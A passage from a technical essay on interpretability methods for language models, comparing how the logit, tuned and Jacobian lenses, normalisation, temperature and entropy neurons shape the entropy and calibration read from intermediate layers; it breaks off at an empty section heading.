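How much the correction matters depends on the model and on what one measures. *Darkness Visible* (2026) reports how often each lens ranks the correct next token first in a 12-layer model, over 204,800 tokens:

| Point in the model | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
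| Input, before any layer | 0.7% | 3.5% |
| After layer 1 | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| After layer 6 | 8.6% | 16.2% |
| After layer 9 | 22.7% | 29.7% |
| After layer 11 | 34.4% | 37.3% |
| After layer 12 | 39.0% | 39.0% |

Both lenses show accuracy rising slowly at first and then faster. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), a study of when open models can explain the behaviour of closed ones, found that its results changed little when it replaced the logit lens with a tuned lens. That check covered 100 prompts and depended on the scores of a positive and a negative answer, which are much easier to read than a distribution over a whole vocabulary.

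The choice of lens has a far larger effect on which tokens appear to be candidates. Gupta and colleagues sorted tokens by their frequency in Wikipedia. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75 percent of the tuned lens's top-ranked tokens were among the ten most common in the corpus. With the logit lens, most of the top-ranked tokens in early layers came from outside the thousand most common, probably because the rankings were almost random and those less common tokens make up nearly the whole vocabulary. Logit lens entropy at such a layer therefore reflects words that have little to do with either the passage or the model's prediction.

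### What an ideal probe reports

A better translation still does not turn entropy into a count of candidates. To see why, imagine a probe with no translation error at all. Let h be the vector at one layer and position, and let p_final be the distribution that the model eventually produces there. Different passages can lead to the same h and to different final distributions. The training loss of the tuned lens is lowest when the probe gives each token v its average final probability over those passages:

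q(v|h) = E[p_final(v) | h]

We can find the entropy of this q by considering the cross-entropy −Σ p_final(v) ln q(v). For any single passage, it equals H(p_final) + KL(p_final‖q). Its average over the passages that share h is −Σ q(v) ln q(v), because the average of p_final is q, and this is the entropy of q. Therefore

H(q) = E[H(p_final) | h] + E[KL(p_final‖q) | h]

The first term is the average entropy of the final output. The second is an observer's uncertainty about what the later layers will do, given only h.

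Suppose that the final output is certain to be A in half the cases and certain to be B in the other half, and that h does not reveal which. The ideal probe gives each a probability of one half. Its entropy is ln 2 and its effective number of candidates is 2, although the final output never contains two options. Two other situations give exactly the same readout:

| Final output | Average final entropy | Observer's uncertainty | Entropy of the probe |
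|---|---|---|---|
| A and B equally likely in every case | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| A at 0.9 in half the cases, B at 0.9 in the rest | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| A certain in half the cases, B certain in the rest | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The first row is the only one where the model's output is divided between two words as the probe suggests. To distinguish the rows, a researcher has to look at the final distributions as well as the probe.

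The identity also applies when a middle layer has higher entropy than the output. Averaged over a body of text, the excess in an ideal probe exactly equals the second term, so all of it is uncertainty about what the later layers will compute. The identity does not show whether any of this uncertainty reflects alternatives that the layer itself represents.

### Why one vector leaves the outcome open

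This uncertainty arises because the probe receives only the current position's vector, while the later layers also attend to vectors at earlier positions. Given all of these vectors, the later layers deterministically compute a single result, so the model as a whole does not have this uncertainty.

In the passage "Anna lent Tom her umbrella. The next day, Tom gave it back to", the vector at the last word may at some early layer encode only that a person's name should follow. "Anna" is still represented only at its own position, and a later attention block copies it to the last word. If the name were "Maria" instead, the early vector at the last word would be practically the same, so an ideal probe would spread its probability over many names. This vector need not contain either name, even though the final output puts nearly all its probability on the correct name in both passages.

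The claim that the model is considering both names is informative only if the intermediate vector itself encodes them. If it were enough that later layers could still produce either name, the model would be considering nearly every word in the vocabulary at an early layer, since later layers can copy almost any word from the context. The entropy can be the same whether the vector encodes both names or only that a name is needed. But if it encodes both, removing the part that encodes "Anna" should make "Anna" less likely in the final output, whereas a vector that encodes only the need for a name has no such part to remove.

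The vector at the answer position may contribute little in early layers. Gupta and colleagues gave Pythia-6.9B a multiple-choice question from MMLU and, at one layer, replaced the vector at the answer position with one from a different task, labeling text as positive or negative. When they replaced the vector at an early layer, the model still answered with one of the options A to D. The later layers had evidently rebuilt the set of options from other positions, so the original vector at that early layer was not needed to determine the set.

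When they made the replacement later, the model answered the multiple-choice question with "positive" or "negative". By then the vector carried information about the answer that outweighed the prompt. That information may have been the pair of labels, as the breadth reading implies, or a label the model had already chosen. They counted both labels as the same result, so we can't distinguish these possibilities from the experiment.

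### Errors of an affine probe

No real probe is ideal, and even the definition of an ideal probe has to limit its computing power. Beyond the first layers, two passages hardly ever produce the same vector, so a probe of unlimited power could use tiny differences between vectors to reconstruct the passage and then do the rest of the model's computation itself. The entropy of its prediction would equal the final entropy at nearly every layer. The observer's uncertainty therefore depends on how much the observer can extract from the vector. Researchers restrict the tuned lens to an affine map partly so that it translates the vector without doing the later layers' computation.

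This restriction adds its own error. For example, a layer might store two features, each either +1 or −1, in a model that outputs A when the features match and B when they differ. The layer's vector fully determines the answer, and the next feed-forward block can easily compute it. But no weighted sum of the two features is higher for both matching pairs than for both differing pairs. If all four combinations are equally common, the best affine probe gives A and B half the probability each. Its entropy is ln 2, while a probe that could multiply the features would have an entropy of zero.

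If q̂ stands for the distribution from the trained probe, its average loss is the sum of two parts:

E[KL(p_final‖q̂)] = E[KL(p_final‖q)] + E[KL(q‖q̂)]

Part of the loss comes from information that the vector lacks, and the rest from the probe's failure to decode information that the vector contains. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) treats the loss that remains after training as a measure of how compatible a layer is with the last one. But a layer could use the same coordinates as the last layer and still leave a large loss, because its vector does not yet contain the information that determines the next word.

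Training a translation does not always help either. *LatentLens* (2026) trained tuned lenses on about 1.15 million positions where vision-language models take in pieces of an image. Averaged over layers, the share of interpretable readings rose by 1.8 percentage points in one pairing of language model and image encoder and fell in the other three. The final output at an image position may be a poor guide to what that position represents.

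### Whether the lens supplies the answer

The tuned lens could have the opposite problem and find information that a layer has not yet computed. *Agentic Large Language Models* concludes from tuned lens results that factual information often emerges much earlier in the network than the logit lens suggests. But the lens at layer 12 is trained to reproduce the last layer's output, so it may do some of the later layers' computation itself. Its prediction would then be too certain, and a layer that still represented several alternatives would appear to represent only one.

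In the model studied in *Darkness Visible*, the tuned lens raises accuracy from 0.7 to 3.5 percent even before the first layer has run, when the vector encodes little more than the current token. The gain must come from what the lens learned in its own training about which tokens are common and which tend to follow which. In the same model, the prediction after "Abraham" is "Lincoln" from the first layer on. An affine map could learn that pairing from the word "Abraham" alone, so the early success is weak evidence that the layer has retrieved the name.

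In *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026) trained tuned lenses for eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. From the first layer, the tuned lens ranked the model's final prediction first at roughly 20 percent of positions, out of a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, while the logit lens rarely did so until late in the network. They infer that early layers "seed a candidate set in superposition", and that a middle phase, about 59 percent of the depth on average, narrows it down.

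A 20 percent success rate in the early layers is less impressive than the size of the vocabulary suggests, because guessing common words may account for much of it. In Gupta and colleagues' test of Pythia-6.9B, about a fifth of the common words that ranked first at the first layer matched the final prediction, though the comparison is only suggestive because the models differ. Lombardo and colleagues also found that the vectors spread over more directions in the first phase. Those extra directions could represent candidate words, but they could equally represent grammar, topic or position. A useful control would be a lens given only the current token, since any accuracy beyond that lens's would have to come from the model's own computation.

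Gupta and colleagues believe that the common words reflect the content of early layers, and they tested whether the lens was responsible instead. Averaged over many passages, the tuned lens gave each token about the same probability as the final layer did. This suggests that the lens was trained well, but it isn't evidence about the layer's content, because an ideal probe would match those averages even if h were pure noise, by always predicting the model's average output. In a more informative test, they retrained the lens with the influence of "the" on the loss reduced by a factor of 1,000, and "the" was still the second most frequent top-ranked token in early layers. Something other than the word's weight in training must therefore raise its rank, either in the vectors or in the unembedding matrix.

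A lens trained to match a model's output may produce an answer at layer 12 that the model has not yet computed. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026), which trains lenses on sequences from a known random process, gives the usual defence that such a lens cannot learn anything the model has not already computed. This is true of the model as a whole, which has computed the answer by the last layer, but not necessarily of the model up to an earlier layer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites evidence that the tuned lens skips intermediate steps more than the logit lens does.

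The lens transforms a single vector without access to the rest of the passage, so any information in its output about earlier words must already be in that vector. When Belrose and colleagues gave Pythia 12B the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities*, the readout became very confident at early layers after the words "It was the best of times". No single word in that phrase determines what follows, so the early layers must have combined several of them. The worry that the lens itself supplies the prediction is therefore most serious when the prediction depends on the current token alone.

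Belrose and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the same information as the lens. They searched for the directions that most affect the tuned lens's output, replaced each vector's component along one direction with its average value, and ran the remaining layers. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the effects on the lens and on the model's final output had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but little effect on the model. This is good evidence that the lens uses information that later layers also use. But layer 18 is three quarters of the way through this 24-layer model, and in a related test on Pythia 160M, the changes in the lens's output and the model's output agreed less well at earlier layers, where the concern is greatest.

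### Entropy under both lenses

Plotting an entropy profile with both lenses for the same model and text would show how much of it comes from mismatched coordinates. The published comparisons don't do this. Belrose and colleagues plot perplexity and bias by layer, *Darkness Visible* reports accuracy, and Gupta and colleagues report average token probabilities. The studies that do plot entropy, by Ali and colleagues and by Rizvi-Martel and colleagues, use only the logit lens.

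The perplexity curves still indicate how a corrected entropy profile should look. If the lens is close to ideal and the model's final probabilities match how often tokens actually occur, the logarithm of the lens's perplexity equals its average entropy. Belrose and colleagues found that tuned lens perplexity tends to fall with each layer, so the corrected entropy should start high and decline towards the entropy of the output. The starting value should be well below the maximum for the vocabulary, because a probe that learns nothing from h can still predict tokens by how common they are.

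The logit lens profiles of GPT models already have roughly this shape, but those of Llama models include the early rise in entropy that Ali and colleagues interpret as expansion. A near-ideal probe should not show such a rise when averaged over ordinary text, unless the vectors become less informative about the final output with depth. If a tuned lens removed the rise, the layers of supposed expansion would be those where the logit lens's predictions change from confident but wrong to uncertain. Skipping those layers would still destroy the model's accuracy, but the damage would no longer be evidence about how many candidate words the model is considering.

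Testing this with Ali and colleagues' code would take little extra work, since trained lenses are available for many common models. The difference between the logit lens and tuned lens profiles would estimate the effect of the mismatch. The remaining difference between the tuned lens profile and the final entropy would combine the observer's uncertainty with the affine map's errors. A more flexible probe trained on the same text would help separate the two.

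## How vector length, normalisation and calibration set the entropy

A trained lens corrects coordinates and scale together, so when it changes a layer's entropy, we can't tell which correction caused the change. Scale needs its own test because changing it can raise or lower the entropy without changing the ranking of the tokens.

### Scale and ranking

Suppose three tokens have logits of 4, 2 and 0. Softmax gives them probabilities of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, so the entropy is 0.44 nats and the effective number is 1.55. If we halve the logits to 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, the entropy rises to 0.83 nats and the effective number rises to 2.30. The tokens stay in the same order, and the gap between the first and second logits still equals the gap between the second and third.

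For the general case, multiply every logit z_i by a scale β, which is 1 divided by the temperature. The entropy then changes at the rate

dH/dβ = −β Var(z)

where Var(z) is the variance of the logits, each weighted by its token's current probability. A variance is never negative, so the entropy cannot rise as the scale grows. At β = 0 it has its maximum, and it falls towards zero as β increases, provided that one token has the highest logit. With GPT-2's vocabulary, a single ranking is therefore compatible with any effective number between 1 and 50,257.

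Rescaling the logits can even reverse which of two layers has the higher entropy. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025), which concerns networks that can return an answer from an intermediate layer, points out that two predictions with the same top probability can differ after the same change of temperature, because the result depends on the rest of the distribution. The earlier example, with half the probability on one token and half on 49,999 others, has an effective number of 447, while four equally likely tokens have an effective number of 4. Doubling all the logits, which is equivalent to halving the temperature, reduces the first number to almost exactly 1 and leaves the second at 4.

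### Vector length with and without normalisation

If a readout omits the final normalisation, the scale of its logits depends on how long the layer's vector is. With ‖h‖ for that length and u for a vector of length 1 in the same direction,

W_U h = ‖h‖ W_U u

so ‖h‖ takes the place of β, and doubling the length of the vector halves the temperature.

A vector's length varies for reasons that have little to do with the next word. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) reports that in GPT-2 Medium, the vector at the first position of a text grows from a length of about 500 to about 3,600 at layer 3, nearly ten times the usual length at other positions. Without normalisation, the readout's temperature at that position would fall by a factor of seven in a single layer, and the entropy would drop with it. But the growth is part of the attention-sink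 mechanism and doesn't mean the model has narrowed down the second word.

Final normalisation removes this problem by giving every vector the same length. Before the learned weights, that length is the square root of the number of coordinates, or about 27.7 for the 768 coordinates of GPT-2 Small. The overall length no longer matters, but the make-up of the vector still does. Let r be the part of the vector that the unembedding matrix turns into logits, and n the part, at right angles to r, that it maps to almost nothing. Leaving aside the learned weights and the subtraction of the mean, the normalised logits are

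√d W_U r / √(‖r‖² + ‖n‖²)

where d is the number of coordinates. The numerator does not contain n, but the denominator does. Adding n therefore has the same effect as a temperature of

T = √(1 + ‖n‖²/‖r‖²)

The temperature is 1.41 if n is as long as r, and 2 if n is 1.73 times as long. A temperature of 2 turns the logits 4, 2 and 0 into 2, 1 and 0 and raises the effective number from 1.55 to 2.30, although r, which contains all the information about the three words, is unchanged.

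In intermediate layers, n is probably larger relative to r than at the end of the network, because these layers have to keep information, such as grammatical roles or positions in the text, that later layers use but that need not affect the logits. If so, the normalised logit lens flattens their distributions even when it ranks the words correctly. Researchers could check this by measuring how much of each layer's vector lies in the directions to which W_U responds least.

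Normalisation can also make the measured entropy too low. If the vector at an early layer is short, normalisation scales it up to the same length as a final-layer vector, so a weak preference for one word can look strong. Leaving normalisation out would keep the preference weak, but would also bring back the other effects of length. Neither method gives the correct entropy of an intermediate layer, because the model doesn't compute an entropy there.

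### Entropy neurons

Some neurons in a model's last layer adjust the output's confidence in this way. A neuron here is one entry in the hidden vector of a feed-forward block. It adds a fixed vector, its output weights, to the residual stream in proportion to its activation. Researchers noticed that a few last-layer neurons in GPT-2 had unusually large output weights but hardly changed the differences between logits. Wes Gurnee and colleagues called them entropy neurons and suspected that they regulated the output's entropy.

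In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024), Stolfo, Wu and colleagues explained how entropy neurons work. Training usually penalises large weights, so these neurons' large weights should have shrunk if they had no function. To find the function, the researchers replaced a neuron's activation with its average and measured the change in the model's loss over 25,600 tokens of web text. They then repeated the measurement while holding the denominator of the final LayerNorm fixed. The two results were about the same for 100 randomly chosen neurons. For six entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small, fixing the denominator made the effect much smaller, so most of their influence must come from rescaling the vector.

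They also decomposed the unembedding matrix into 768 directions, ordered by how strongly the matrix responds to each. The response dropped to almost zero for roughly the last dozen, and the entropy neurons wrote almost exclusively to those directions. In the notation above, they lengthen n without changing r. The same kind of neuron appeared in Pythia, Phi, Gemma and Llama models with up to 7 billion parameters.

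A single entropy neuron can have a large effect on entropy. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small passages of 100 tokens, each followed by an exact copy. During the copy the model can predict most tokens from the first occurrence, and its output entropy falls. When they capped one entropy neuron's activation at its average from the first occurrence, the entropy fell by up to another 70 percent. Where the fall was that large, the neuron had produced most of the remaining entropy. It had added no new candidates, because it shrinks all logit differences in the same proportion. This shrinking slightly increases the loss when the model's prediction is correct and prevents a very large loss when a confident prediction is wrong.

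Stolfo and colleagues also found token frequency neurons, which raise or lower each token's logit according to how common the token is. In Pythia 410M, outputs with higher entropy tended to be closer to the token frequencies in the training data (the correlation between entropy and KL divergence from those frequencies was −0.63). These neurons do change the ranking of tokens, but they favour or disfavour the same tokens regardless of the context. A rise in entropy that moves the output towards those frequencies gives probability to common words such as "the" and "of", whether or not they make sense as the next word.

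Later work supports this account. Baroni and colleagues removed LayerNorm from GPT-2 models by replacing its denominator with a constant, one block at a time, and fine-tuning the model after each replacement. With a constant denominator, an entropy neuron cannot change the scale. In the altered GPT-2 Medium, setting the three strongest entropy neurons to their average activation no longer affected the loss. The average entropy of the output was 2.53, compared with 2.86 in the original model, which lowers the effective number of candidates by more than a quarter, from about 17.5 to 12.6. The altered model still predicted text almost as well, with a loss of 2.64 instead of 2.54 on one test set.

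The entropy neurons may not account for the whole drop. Baroni and colleagues suspect that other parts of the network contribute. The figures also compare the altered model with the original rather than with the control model, which was fine-tuned in the same way but kept LayerNorm. The entropy neurons had less effect in that control than in the original, too.

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found largely the same entropy neurons before and after post-training, with similar weights, and concludes that they cannot explain the difference in confidence. That conclusion goes a little far, because the paper compares the neurons' output weights. Post-training could leave those weights unchanged and still lower the model's output entropy by changing the neurons' inputs so that they are less active. Researchers are still studying what activates these neurons. *Context Copying Modulation*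 (2025) builds on evidence from Stolfo and colleagues that induction heads, the attention heads that continue repeated text, drive entropy neurons, and investigates whether the neurons help to regulate copying from the context.

The entropy neurons that Stolfo and colleagues studied are in the last feed-forward block, so their adjustment affects the final entropy but not the entropies that the logit lens gives at earlier layers. A change in entropy at the last layer may therefore be a change in scale, even if it looks like a final step in choosing between words.

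### Formulas and code

An entropy figure is hard to interpret without knowing whether the researchers normalised the intermediate vectors, and the published formula does not always match what they did. The formula in Ali and colleagues' paper applies the output matrix directly to each layer's vector, but their published code for GPT-2 first passes the vectors through the model's final LayerNorm. Tan and colleagues include normalisation in the mapping from vectors to logits, but later explain that their default method skips it at intermediate layers. Including it raises the share of probability that those layers give to the final layer's top tokens.

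Other studies describe a bare softmax(W_U h). *ConfLayers* (2026), which speeds up text generation by skipping layers, applies the unembedding matrix to the outputs of attention and feed-forward blocks. It then limits the logits to a fixed range for numerical stability, which may itself change the entropy. *A transformer architecture alteration to incentivise externalised reasoning* (2026), which trains models to stop at an early layer when they can, applies the unembedding matrix to each layer's activations.

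| Study | Final normalisation at intermediate layers | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Ali and colleagues | Yes | Code, although the formula omits it |
| *TriLens* | Yes | Formula |
| Tan and colleagues | Not by default | Explanation of the default method |
| Rizvi-Martel and colleagues | No | Formula |
| *ConfLayers* | Not mentioned | Description of the method |
| *A transformer architecture alteration to incentivise externalised reasoning* | Not mentioned | Description of the method |

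The last three entries are less certain than the first three, because a study's code may apply the normalisation even when its formula omits it, as in Ali and colleagues' study.

Applying normalisation consistently can still mislead. *TriLens* applies the same readout to the residual stream and, separately, to what each attention and feed-forward block adds to it. Normalisation rescales all of these vectors to the same length, so a block that adds almost nothing can still produce a very concentrated distribution. The entropy of that distribution therefore doesn't measure how far the block moves the model's prediction.

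If Tan and colleagues also used their default method for their entropy profiles, they applied normalisation only at the last layer, so any jump in entropy there would coincide with a change of formula. They found that entropy rose at the last layer in QwQ-32B but not in their other reasoning models, and they attribute this to lighter post-training. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found almost no entropy at the last layer of QwQ-32B. The two studies used different text, which could explain why their results differ, but the disagreement is hard to assess without profiles that use one formula throughout.

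Some studies divide the entropy by its maximum to get a value between 0 and 1, as *ConfLayers* does before subtracting the result from 1 to get a confidence score. This makes vocabularies of different sizes easier to compare, but it doesn't correct for the scale of the logits, so logits of 4, 2 and 0 still give a different value from logits of 2, 1 and 0.

### Two targets for calibration

Whether the logits have the right scale depends on what the probabilities should match. One possible target is the correct answer. A readout is calibrated against it if, among the predictions to which it gives a probability of 0.7, about 70 percent are correct. To measure how far a readout is from this, researchers sort its predictions into bins by confidence (the probability of the top token) and compute the expected calibration error,

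ECE = Σ (n_m / N) |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

where n_m is the number of predictions in bin m and N is the total. If 60 predictions have an average confidence of 0.9 and an accuracy of 0.7, while another 40 have 0.6 for both, the error is 0.6 × 0.2, or 0.12. The maximum calibration error is the gap in the worst bin, here 0.2.

The other target is the model's own final output. A readout at layer 20 is calibrated against it if tokens that the readout gives a particular probability, such as 0.3, have that same probability on average in the final output. This target is more relevant to how many words the model is considering, because a wrong word can still be a candidate. *A transformer architecture alteration to incentivise externalised reasoning* compares each layer with the final output by KL divergence. This is a stricter standard than calibration, because the divergence is zero only if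 the two distributions agree in every case, not just on average.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) argues that calibration against correct answers emerges from training with cross-entropy loss, the standard loss for next-token prediction. It also predicts that reinforcement learning can destroy this calibration. The argument gives a reason to expect calibration only at the last layer, because pretraining never applies that loss to intermediate layers.

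In models for tabular data, a readout can rank cases well and still give poor probabilities. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) passed each layer's output to the model's own decoder and compared the results with those of decoders trained for each layer. From the middle layers on, the original decoder ranked cases as well as the trained ones by ROC-AUC, which depends only on the order of the scores. But its balanced accuracy, which depends on where the line between classes falls, was substantially lower. If the predicted class is the most probable one, a wrong temperature alone would not produce this gap, because temperature doesn't change which class is most probable. The original decoder must also have favoured some classes over others, so correcting the temperature would not have been enough.

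### Late changes in confidence

Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025), in *Calibration Across Layers*, measured calibration against correct answers at every layer of several language models, using the logit lens with the final normalisation. Their main test was MMLU, with about 14,000 four-option questions. In Phi-2, accuracy stayed near 25 percent, which is chance, until layer 22 and levelled off at layer 25 or 26. The calibration error then rose until about layer 28 and fell until layer 31, the last layer, while accuracy hardly changed. Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B showed a similar pattern. Joshi and colleagues call the final decline a confidence correction phase, in which the model reduces its overconfidence after settling on an answer.

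If the model has settled on its answers and becomes less confident in them, the entropy over the options will generally rise. If higher entropy meant more candidates, this rise would mean that the model was considering more options in the last three layers, after it had already decided. A change of scale is a simpler explanation. However, steady accuracy does not prove that individual answers stayed the same, because gains on some questions could offset losses on others.

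The model may also never be overconfident in the sense that the phase's name suggests. The overconfident distribution at layer 28 exists only in the logit lens, and the model never outputs it. Joshi and colleagues mention a study of image classifiers that found the opposite pattern, with the best calibration in the middle layers. That study trained a separate classifier on each layer. Training also fits the scale of a classifier's probabilities, so the readout may explain part of the difference.

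To test one of two possible mechanisms, they removed the 5, 10 or 15 percent of directions to which Phi-2's unembedding matrix responds least, and found only small fluctuations in calibration. This doesn't rule out entropy neurons, because removing those directions from the matrix leaves the normalisation unchanged. Anything an entropy neuron writes in those directions still enters the normalisation's denominator and flattens the logits.

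In the other experiment, they averaged the changes that Phi-2's last three layers make to the residual stream and added a small multiple of this average direction to the vectors. This reduced the calibration error without lowering accuracy, even on datasets that had not been used to find the direction. The direction was not confined to those that the unembedding matrix barely responds to, so a model can probably regulate its confidence in other ways too, such as by lowering the top logit directly. Similar directions in the Llama models and Mistral-7B did not give consistent improvements. The correction phase was also hard to identify on four smaller datasets, where accuracy kept rising throughout the network.

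In *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*, Singh, Goyal and Sharma (2026) found a similar late correction on a different task. They asked three instruction-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters whether news articles were real or fake, with A and B as the possible answers. On all three datasets, confidence overshot accuracy in the upper layers and then came down. On one dataset, LLaMA-3-8B finished with an accuracy of 0.87 and a calibration error of 0.016. On a harder dataset of celebrity news, its accuracy was 0.60 and its calibration error was 0.17.

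Singh and colleagues calculated confidence in two ways. One uses the most probable token in the whole vocabulary, and the other uses only the answer letters A and B, with their probabilities rescaled to sum to 1. At the last layer, the two differed by at most about 0.05 on the study's main calibration results. But in the middle layers, the most probable token in the whole vocabulary was often an ordinary word rather than an answer letter.

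The choice between these measures greatly changes the apparent number of candidates. Suppose a middle layer gives "the" a probability of 0.30, A 0.02 and B 0.01, and spreads the remaining 0.67 evenly over 10,000 other tokens. The effective number is about 1,000 over the whole vocabulary and 1.9 over the two letters. Almost all of the first figure comes from tokens that cannot answer the question. The second makes the model look undecided between A and B, but the effective number for two options always lies between 1 and 2, even if the vector is random.

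The same choice makes it hard to compare the two studies' results below the upper layers. Singh and colleagues say their full-vocabulary measure is the one Joshi and colleagues used, yet they find accuracy near zero in the early layers, where Joshi and colleagues report 25 percent. That is chance level for four options, as would be expected if the prediction had to be one of the four letters. Joshi and colleagues describe using the probabilities of the option letters, but their formal definition of confidence refers to the whole vocabulary.

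### Fitting a temperature to each layer

To find out how much of an entropy profile comes from scale, researchers can fit one temperature for each layer. The readout becomes

p_ℓ = softmax(W_U norm(h_ℓ) / T_ℓ)

and T_ℓ is the value that gives the lowest average loss on a sample of text, measured against either the correct next token or the final output. This keeps every ranking as it was, so scale accounts for the whole difference between the profiles before and after fitting. If a peak in the middle layers disappears, it was a matter of scale. The profiles of Ali and colleagues and of Tan and colleagues have no such correction.

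Fitting also determines what the resulting entropy means. Write β for 1/T_ℓ and y for the target token. The loss and the entropy at one position are

loss = ln Σ e^(βz_i) − βz_y

entropy = ln Σ e^(βz_i) − βz̄

where z̄ is the average logit under the readout's own probabilities. The average loss is lowest when its derivative with respect to β, which is the average of z̄ − z_y, equals zero. The average of z̄ is then the same as the average of z_y, so the average entropy must equal the average loss.

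This gives a quick check that needs no fitting. A layer's logits are too large if its average entropy is lower than its average loss, and too small if its average entropy is higher. The first layers of Llama models, where entropy is low, would probably fail this check. Shi and colleagues found that one option dominates in those layers, which implies poor predictions and a high loss. A fitted temperature would flatten those distributions, and the early rise in entropy that Ali and colleagues call expansion could shrink or vanish. The rise would remain only if the readout's predictions became worse over those layers.

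If the target is the final output, the loss is a cross-entropy and the equality becomes

average H(p_ℓ) = average H(p_final) + average KL(p_final‖p_ℓ)

This resembles the identity for an ideal probe, where the second term was entirely uncertainty about what later layers would do. Here that term also includes errors from reading the vector in the wrong coordinates, which a temperature cannot correct. Plotting the raw logit lens, the temperature-fitted logit lens and the tuned lens together would help to separate these errors from the effect of scale. The gap between the raw and temperature-fitted profiles shows the effect of scale, and the gap between the temperature-fitted and tuned-lens profiles mostly reflects coordinates and offsets.

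A single temperature per layer corrects the entropy only roughly, because the proportion of the vector that W_U hardly responds to can differ from one token to the next. In the last layer, entropy neurons continually change that proportion. A temperature that is right on average can therefore be wrong at particular positions, including the uncertain ones that matter most for judging whether high entropy means more candidate words. Researchers could fit the temperature separately for different kinds of position, such as function words and names, to see how much the best value varies.

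The fit also depends on the text. Singh and colleagues used existing test sets in which a language model had rewritten real articles in the style of tabloids and fake ones in the style of CNN or The New York Times. On the dataset where LLaMA-3-8B had been almost perfectly calibrated, accuracy fell on average to 56 percent of its original value and the calibration error rose by 0.32. A temperature fitted to the original articles would hardly have changed the output, so nearly all of this error would have remained. Under the most damaging rewriting, accuracy was 0.37. No temperature could calibrate the model there, because with two options its confidence can't fall below 0.5, even at an infinite temperature.

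Even a perfectly fitted temperature would not show that a layer represents several words. A readout that ignored the layer's vector and always returned each token's frequency in ordinary text would be calibrated against the next token, but its entropy would be high because it had no information about the passage.

Calibration also can't show whether a vector encodes several names or only what they have in common, as in the umbrella example. If a fitted readout gives "Paris" and "Lyon" a probability of 0.5 each, the vector may encode both names, or only that the answer is a large French city, which raises both logits because the two token vectors share that feature. Both kinds of vector could produce exactly the same logits, so adjusting the scale can't distinguish them.

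## What the decoded words stand for

Even a readout with the right coordinates and scale can decode words that the model is not choosing between. *J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article on the Hugging Face website, gives an example from Gemma 3 4B, an open model with 34 layers. The prompt is "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the logit lens, "been", "not" and "a" rank high around layer 15, "spider" and "legs" appear after layer 26, and "eight" appears at layer 29. With the Jacobian lens, "spiders" ranks first from layer 22 to layer 24, and then words such as "legs" and "claws" replace it.

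"Eight" is a sensible next word. "Been", "not" and "a" can also follow "has", but they are so common that a readout might return them for almost any passage. "Spider" can't follow "has" at all. It names the animal that the model has to identify before it can give the number of legs. A decoded token can therefore be any of these:

- a real alternative, which the model could still output at this position
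- a default guess, which is a frequent word that the readout returns when it has little information about the passage
- a concept in use, which the model has computed and may draw on but will not output next
- noise, which has no connection with the passage or the output

Entropy depends only on the probabilities of the decoded words, not on what the words stand for. High entropy is therefore evidence that the model is considering many next words only if most of the probability is on real candidates for the next word.

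### The Jacobian lens

Concepts in use are easiest to see with the Jacobian lens, because nobody fitted it to predict the next token. Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). For each layer ℓ they compute one matrix,

J_ℓ = E[∂h_(L,t′) / ∂h_(ℓ,t)]

The expression in brackets is a Jacobian, a table of derivatives. It records how much each coordinate of the final-layer vector at position t′ would change if each coordinate of layer ℓ's vector at position t changed very slightly. The average E runs over positions t, over every t′ at the same position or a later one, and over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens that resemble pretraining data. The readout is

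p_ℓ = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector as it is, this is the logit lens.

The averaging determines what the decoded words mean. In the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", strengthening the representation of "spider" would make "8" more likely. In most other texts it would not have this effect, but it would often make the model more likely to write "spider" at some point. Averaging over many texts dilutes the effect on "8" and keeps the effect on "spider". The resulting lens vector for each token at each layer (a row of W_U J_ℓ) is the direction that generally makes the model more likely to write that token, now or later.

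The tuned lens instead learns which outputs tend to accompany a vector. If vectors that encode "spider" in questions about legs usually precede the output "8", a tuned lens can return "8" before the model has computed it. Gurnee and colleagues found that the tuned lens tends to "skip ahead" like this. On a prompt whose answer was "red", the Jacobian lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red". The tuned lens gave "red" from 38 percent of the way up the network onwards. The logit lens found "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers but returned fragments such as "vah" and "valea" below 58 percent.

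They also compared the lenses on six sets of prompts, each with a known intermediate concept that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The Jacobian lens ranked these concepts highest in all six sets. It beat the logit lens modestly in two sets and substantially in the other four, and the tuned lens came last. The tuned lens found almost nothing in two sets where the next token was uninformative at the decoded position. We would expect a lens that predicts the next token to fail there.

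The order was nearly reversed when the lenses were compared on how well they predicted the model's output. The tuned lens matched the final distribution best at every depth, and the Jacobian lens matched it worst through most of the network. The paper also plots the entropy of all three lenses by layer on the same text, which the earlier lens comparisons do not do, but its discussion is about how well the lenses match the output.

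The Jacobian lens's probabilities have no calibrated scale either, because final normalisation discards any constant factor in J_ℓ and the method doesn't fit a temperature. Its token ranking can therefore be informative even though its entropy is largely arbitrary.

### Concepts that will not come next

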